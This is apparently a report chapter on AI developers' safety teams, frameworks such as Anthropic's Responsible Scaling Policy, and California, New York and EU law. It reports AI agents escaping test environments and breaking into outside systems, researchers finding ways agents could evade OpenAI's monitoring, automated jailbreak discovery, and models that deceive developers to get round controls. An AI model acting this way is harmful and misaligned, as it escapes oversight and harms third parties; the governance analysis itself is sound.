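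The best evidence on budgets comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team. According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation found that the team received only about 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, much of it on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had promised a fifth over four years, and the team lasted ten months, so a slow start would not necessarily have broken the promise. But Leike said when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. It seems that management had given the team too little computing power before closing it. Altman later told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is a much vaguer commitment than the original promise.

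The strongest evidence that AI companies have not abandoned safety testing is that it can still delay a release. Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's resignation, OpenAI shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, two months after it had supposedly disbanded the team responsible for such tests. A company that had given up on safety testing would not have shelved a major launch over a failed test. The case is less typical, though, because journalists, governments and OpenAI's own staff were all watching the company after the Hugging Face incident. NASA also took more care in the years just after an accident. A delay in a year without such scrutiny, over the objections of a product group, would be better evidence that failed tests will continue to stop launches.

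It is less clear who at OpenAI is responsible for safety as a whole. Constantin argued that after the July changes no single team was. The Hugging Face incident suggests why this matters. A cybersecurity specialist might test whether a model can break into a server, an alignment researcher whether it would do so unasked, and an engineer whether the test environment can contain it. Each could reach a reassuring answer and still miss what happens when a capable model, a poorly chosen task and a weak barrier combine.

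OpenAI says Jain has that overview. One accountable person may well be better than a team with a vacant top job. But under the July arrangement the safety teams report to Glaese, who also has research goals to meet, so a conflict between safety and research would first reach someone with an interest in both. Above them, the board of the OpenAI Foundation has a safety and security committee with the final say on safety decisions, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined it in September. The committee can act as an independent check only if it hears bad news. It could also hear such news from the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November, under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

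Altman has been chief executive throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023. In 2026, OpenAI therefore still resembled the Indian textile firms, where the owners stayed and the plant managers left.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has also lost safety staff, but it has had no publicly known series of team closures, so OpenAI's record should not be treated as typical of the industry. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports. Jacob Coxon, who trained models and was not on a safety team, left in September. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, but he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Philbrick (2026).

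Anthropic also gained researchers who left OpenAI. Leike joined within weeks of leaving and kept working on the problem that Superalignment had been set up to solve. For some of the researchers, the team's closure meant a change of employer, though from inside OpenAI it looks like abandonment. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and still run it, so its safety teams have never worked under a chief executive who did not share the founders' reasons for having them.

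Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of advanced AI reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. The growth is a sign of continuity at a time when OpenAI was losing much of its equivalent staff, but the report is the team's own account and is more than two years old. It is also unclear how the team would fare without Legg's sponsorship.

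## The published safety frameworks of AI developers

Safety frameworks are easier for outsiders to follow than safety teams, because companies publish them and anyone can compare one version with the next. A company can close a safety team without outsiders learning much about what the team did.

Each framework is a set of conditional promises. For example, a developer may promise to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The strictest promise is to stop if the safeguards are not ready. Keeping it could cost a company months of sales, so it is probably the first promise a company would want to weaken.

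### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting the idea, and the British government was asking developers for similar policies before its AI summit that November. In a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support and said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

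Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition for staff helps to spread practices like these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The account is favourable to his own company but plausible, since frontier developers compete for many of the same researchers.

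Governments then set a deadline at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February. xAI's was only a draft, which the company promised to finish within three months but did not finish until August.

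In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted 12 companies with frameworks in December 2025. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had none, including IBM, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it had little frontier work left for a framework to cover. Counts from 2026 onwards are not comparable, because California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

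This looks partly like the spread of a fashion. The first three companies employed people who were already worried about catastrophic risks, while most of the others published their frameworks after signing a public pledge with a deadline. Tolbert and Zucker found a similar pattern in city governments. But 12 companies are too few to test the theory, and some of the later ones may have been just as worried. The decline that defines a fashion had also not begun by late 2025, at least if decline means companies withdrawing their frameworks, so any weakening would have to be found in the frameworks' wording.

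### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with the passages they relied on.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

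| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The widest gap is in governance, although closing it requires no new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

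Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also avoided committing to costly steps, saying, for example, that they "may consider" a pause. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which came from an earlier SaferAI paper. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young field will naturally do worse than industries with decades of practice. They also warn that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that documented commitments may not match what companies do. Practice could be worse than the documents suggest, as it was at NASA in 2002 despite an impressive safety structure on paper, or better, since a cautious developer might run more tests than its lawyers are willing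 to promise.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's policy is the oldest and one of the best documented, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic (2023) described the first version as a public commitment that would "evolve over time". It covered catastrophes that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models.

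In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company suggested that the most notable part of its safety framework was its commitment to pause training larger models or "delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, the tests could not show that the model was as far below the danger level as the policy required. The company judged that these lapses had posed at most minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

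The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published in October 2024, kept the central commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. It also replaced several fixed testing rules with general requirements. It added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and a requirement to report on both a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

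In May 2025 Anthropic slightly narrowed a security requirement shortly before first applying it. The company's third safety level, ASL-3, required it to protect its models against theft, except by the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

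The company's argument for the change was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards and using it to make weapons, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model added little to that risk. Within about a week, the company both narrowed the ASL-3 standard and took on the burden of meeting it as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it.

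### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the general promise to stop. The company now lists its own plans separately from the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to MarketNews's summary of the announcement, Anthropic also found that capability thresholds were blurrier than it had expected, that regulation was moving slowly, and that the highest safety levels were almost impossible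 for one company to reach alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
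- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Many readers of the 2023 policy would have expected its promise to matter most in that situation. But the earlier versions were not quite as firm as they looked, because Anthropic could always revise them and had warned in them that it might lower its requirements if other developers went ahead without similar ones.

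The collective action argument is hard to dismiss, because a unilateral pause could leave the world with the same dangerous models, made by less careful people. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

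GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, cautiously welcomed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it had promised to make a good argument for safety and would itself judge whether the argument was good.

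Mowshowitz is right about most decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous.

In return for the looser promise, Anthropic agreed to disclose more. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that must set out the total risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit. Anthropic must show an outside reviewer an almost unredacted version if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

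The table shows how the promises changed in each revision. "Mixed" means that some became stricter and others weaker.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent testing and fewer fixed methods; new research threshold and internal reports | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
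| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to stop; regular Risk Reports and public goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; reminder that the company may pause whenever it likes | Neither |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
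| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised research threshold; fewer employees see the full Risk Report; the public version must disclose redactions | Mixed |

The change to the weapons threshold shows that even one clause can be hard to classify as stricter or looser. In February the threshold covered weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, which is stricter. But the model now has to be able to replace scarce human experts, which is looser than the earlier requirement that it give significant help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called this a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon.

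### The Safety Roadmap

The rewrite also created a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it has promised to try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them. It hopes that publishing them will push its departments to cooperate on work that competes with commercial priorities.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals, so outsiders can check them. By 19 October 2026, five of the goals from February had left the list:

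| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how keeping customers' data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April, with later deadlines of their own |
| Propose policies for governments | 1 July 2026 | Judged complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |
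| Find ways round its safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

The evidence is clearest for the last of these. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It built an automated system to find them too, and compared the system's results with the outsiders' on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but it had set the general standard for success eight months earlier.

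Anthropic delayed one of the security projects but did not drop it. The goal was to build a small prototype of how its research would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May it moved the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic security improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal, though it had not focused on physical security controls. A count of completed goals would not show the delay or the gap, but Anthropic disclosed both.

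The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to study its models' behaviour, test its own methods on models that it had deliberately made untrustworthy, and check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic did much of this but admits that it tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. It also stopped running the training-data check routinely, because the check had found nothing that its other reviews were missing.

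That may be a sensible saving. But NASA also cut inspections during a run of good results, and a check for rare errors will usually find nothing. Anthropic did repeat its check on a recent sample before retiring the goal and again found nothing, which is better evidence than an absence of accidents. Since then the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment (making sure that models do not cause harm of their own accord). The company says it is considering which goals would be most useful and still plans to keep the public constitution up to date.

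Anthropic also added work, including the physical security of data centres and two policy proposals due in December 2026 and January 2027. The company updates the Roadmap often and records missed or altered targets, so the document doesn't look neglected. However, nobody outside the company decides whether it has met its targets.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold for automated research matters most, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on it, but the company has found it hard to define. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Under the new one, a model would cross the threshold if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one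 year.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), either of two conditions is enough. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

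The revision that took effect on 8 July narrowed the second condition. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much, overall progress would stay steady and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants to detect when AI progress starts to feed on itself, and it reasons that steady progress suggests this has not happened.

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met it,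 based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

The distinction affects Anthropic's current obligations. Its duty to seek an outside review applies to highly capable models, and it does not think it has released one. Its promises to delay extend to models it will "imminently" develop, but they also depend on what competitors are doing. The announcement therefore did not automatically halt anything. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed the required safeguards in place before training or releasing a model that had crossed the equivalent threshold.

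This is the clearest practical effect of the February rewrite. Still, a company that revised its thresholds only to avoid crossing them probably would not have announced in a filing to investors that it had crossed one. The company also let METR publish a less favourable view of its earlier assessment.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their promises about competitors before Anthropic did. These were the main changes to their frameworks up to the end of 2025:

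| Developer and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each dangerous capability, and a first approach to models that might deceive their developers | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on safeguards as well as capabilities | Tighter |
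| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two levels of dangerous capability instead of four levels of risk | Neither |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer among the risks it tracks under the framework | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may change if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter |
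| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety reviews extended to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | Tighter |

OpenAI's clause about competitors allows the company to relax a safeguard only after it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

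By February 2026, the first three companies to publish frameworks had all made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did. GovAI feared that Anthropic's change would give others an excuse, but the other two companies had already made this kind of change. Competition explains these changes better than fashion does, and it weakened the most demanding promises while leaving the frameworks in place.

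### A release delayed by six weeks

A developer that weakens its promises may still act cautiously. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei said the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

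Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Staff can use a powerful model for months before the public sees it, so a company that delayed only the release would keep most of the research benefit. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses new frontier models to train their successors.

Amodei called the delays "costly" without giving a figure, but six weeks is a long time when competitors release new models every few months. The delays are stronger evidence against decay than another published report would be, because the company gave up something it wanted. OpenAI's decision to shelve a version of Astra that had failed its safety tests is also evidence against decay. In July 2025, OpenAI had also treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence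 that the model could help a novice do serious harm.

None of this shows that the frameworks themselves would hold back a reluctant company. Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's general approach, and the company's current policy allows such a pause but does not clearly require one. He co-founded the company and has argued for years that it should set an example. A successor less interested in that could have released the model on time, quite possibly without breaching the policy.

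The circumstances also favoured caution. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from test environments, and some had broken into outside systems. Anthropic was also campaigning for a law that could make all frontier developers pause, and accepting a pause itself would make it easier to ask competitors to do the same.

The delay is nevertheless the opposite of decay, because Anthropic was holding back a finished model in November 2026 even though its written promise to stop was weaker than it had been in September 2023.

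### Learning or retreat

Changes to a framework are hard to interpret because the science of testing AI changes too. A framework that had stayed the same for three years would suggest that nobody was using it. A test that was difficult in 2023 may be trivial for a 2026 model, and a company that still relied on it would learn nothing. Anthropic's original policy required a safety margin that its researchers turned out to be unable to measure reliably.

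Experts can also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. If their models posed similar risks, at most one of the companies was right, but neither change shows that the company had lost interest in safety.

The timing of a revision is some evidence of the company's motive. A company that relaxes a rule long before the rule affects it has probably changed its mind about the risk, while one that does so just before the rule would become burdensome may simply want to avoid the burden. Several of Anthropic's revisions, including the change to ASL-3 and the February rewrite, came close to when the old wording would have mattered. But that is also when a company studies its rules most closely and discovers their faults. One of the main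 drafters of the February rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so the difficulty of assessing Claude Opus 4.6 cannot have been the original reason.

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold. He considers this both good and bad. It avoids pointless delays, but NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle in the same way. Which outcome follows depends on whether anyone without a stake in the release can reject the change. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trustees, who cannot veto them.

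It also helps if the company explains what it changed. Anthropic records its revisions, so critics can date them to the week, and it usually gives reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. A company that documents its revisions fully may therefore look less reliable than a competitor that deletes a sentence without anyone noticing.

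## Laws, outside assessors and a new profession

The largest AI developers can no longer lawfully delete an important promise from their safety frameworks without telling anyone. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish a framework, follow it and explain any major change. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union regulates the models themselves.

If a developer's leaders lose interest in safety, the two state laws will make it much harder for them to drop the published documents than the teams and tests behind them.

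### What the three laws require

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | AI Act, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Broadly the same developers, if their models are in use or development in New York | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; the strictest duties usually start at 10²⁵ operations |
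| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents | Much the same | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, secure them, report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
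| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects a framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its own use of a model before release. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

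When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

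New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, as in California. The main difference may be who supervises them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce the act, so it could make the duties more specific without a new law.

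The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, and protect them against theft.

A code of practice published in July 2025 spells out how to do this. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a framework, give the AI Office access to it, report on each model before release, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the act's requirements in some other way.

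A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue, for one violation of SB 53, while the EU could fine it $300 million.

### Following a framework and weakening it

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework promises. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get round the model's safeguards. The developer finishes such a model, and the testers can still get round them.

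If the developer releases the model anyway, it breaks the law by not complying with its framework. If it also announces that the testers failed, it has probably made an unlawful false statement. Taking the framework off its website would be another violation.

But the developer could first change the framework to promise only to "consider" the testers' results. SB 53 requires a company that makes a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. The developer can then release the same model with the same weak safeguards and comply with SB 53.

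The timing is also unclear. The 30 days run from the change, so a developer might change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new wording nearly a month later. A court might decide that the company had to follow the published version in the meantime, but the law doesn't explicitly require this. The law also doesn't define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted.

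The rule is still useful. Stelling and colleagues complained that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and SB 53 now lets journalists, investors and staff compare each new version with the last and dispute the company's stated reason for the change. A company that cares about its reputation may find a weak justification too embarrassing to publish, but the rule only adds some paperwork for a company that doesn't care.

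Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework that the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy would probably not violate SB 53's rule on following a framework, but Anthropic could still be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Even if the modification rule had applied to the Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not have prevented the February 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic published both the new text and its reasons.

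Companies would find it harder to satisfy European law by rewriting their promises. A company that weakened its framework would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the AI Act itself requires it. If the Commission decides that the company's measures are inadequate, it can demand better ones and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw the model. However, the act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, and the Commission hasn't yet shown how strictly it will interpret the duty.

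### What a developer could lawfully stop

| Practice | Under SB 53 | Under the EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Having a safety framework | Compulsory for large developers, who must publish it | Companies that signed the code's safety chapter must have one and show it to the AI Office |
| A dedicated safety team | Optional | Optional, though the code asks for clear responsibilities and enough resources |
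| Testing before release | Depends largely on what the framework promises | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Outside assessment | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | The code expects it, with exceptions for models similar to safe ones and for cases where no suitable assessor is available |

A new chief executive could therefore close the safety team without breaking any of these laws, as long as someone still did the work the framework promised. In California, the chief executive could also end outside assessments after removing any promise of them from the framework. The company would then have to disclose in its next model's report that no outsiders had taken part.

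SB 53 protects frameworks from abandonment but does much less to prevent decay. It requires "internal governance practices" to ensure that a company carries out its framework, but it doesn't set how many people should do the work or require them to be independent of the managers who set the launch date. NASA could probably have met a similar requirement in 2002, the year before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

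### Enforcement so far

The first serious enforcement came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

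California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026) and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state still has to prove these accusations.

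Public nuisance is a much older and broader legal claim than a breach of SB 53, and it doesn't depend on what a company wrote in its framework. That may matter here because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that hurt nobody would be reportable only if it fit the fourth category, which it might not.

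The European Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic later voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

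The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover them.

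Stanciuc writes that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, has also argued that the act can apply once a company starts using a system internally, even if it never sells the system. On that reading, a company that gives an agent real work has put it into service, while one that is still testing the agent probably has not. This helps the Commission more with models that staff already use every day than with a failed test.

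If the exemption applies to these incidents, the strictest of the three laws will not cover some of the most dangerous work. SB 53 has weaker penalties but explicitly requires frameworks to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The Commission also needs enough experts to understand what companies send it. Before its full powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. These numbers are small for regulating a whole industry, but there are few frontier developers to watch.

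### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* compared them with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

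OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

In its first results, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, along with its criticism of the August Risk Report, but readers could not check much of the evidence.

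An earlier METR project led to a more practical change. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, also an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring training by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for success). OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. A safety department that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to allow such close testing.

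The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' independence. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. None of the three laws requires a company to host resident assessors, so either developer could presumably end its arrangement or decline to renew it. The assessors could also leave, and a public resignation would embarrass the company.

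INPO's inspections are harder to refuse because nuclear operators need them for insurance and accredited training. AI companies don't yet need METR's presence for anything comparable. METR would become harder to remove if insurers, large customers or the AI Office began to rely on its reports, as the EU's code could encourage them to. The arrangements are also very new, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them while governments were investigating the summer's incidents. Whether the companies renew them in a quieter year will be more informative.

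### AI governance as an occupation

American equal opportunity programmes survived the 1980s partly because specialists inside companies had careers that depended on them. AI governance, the work of making sure an organisation uses or builds AI responsibly and lawfully, has some of what it needs to become a similar profession.

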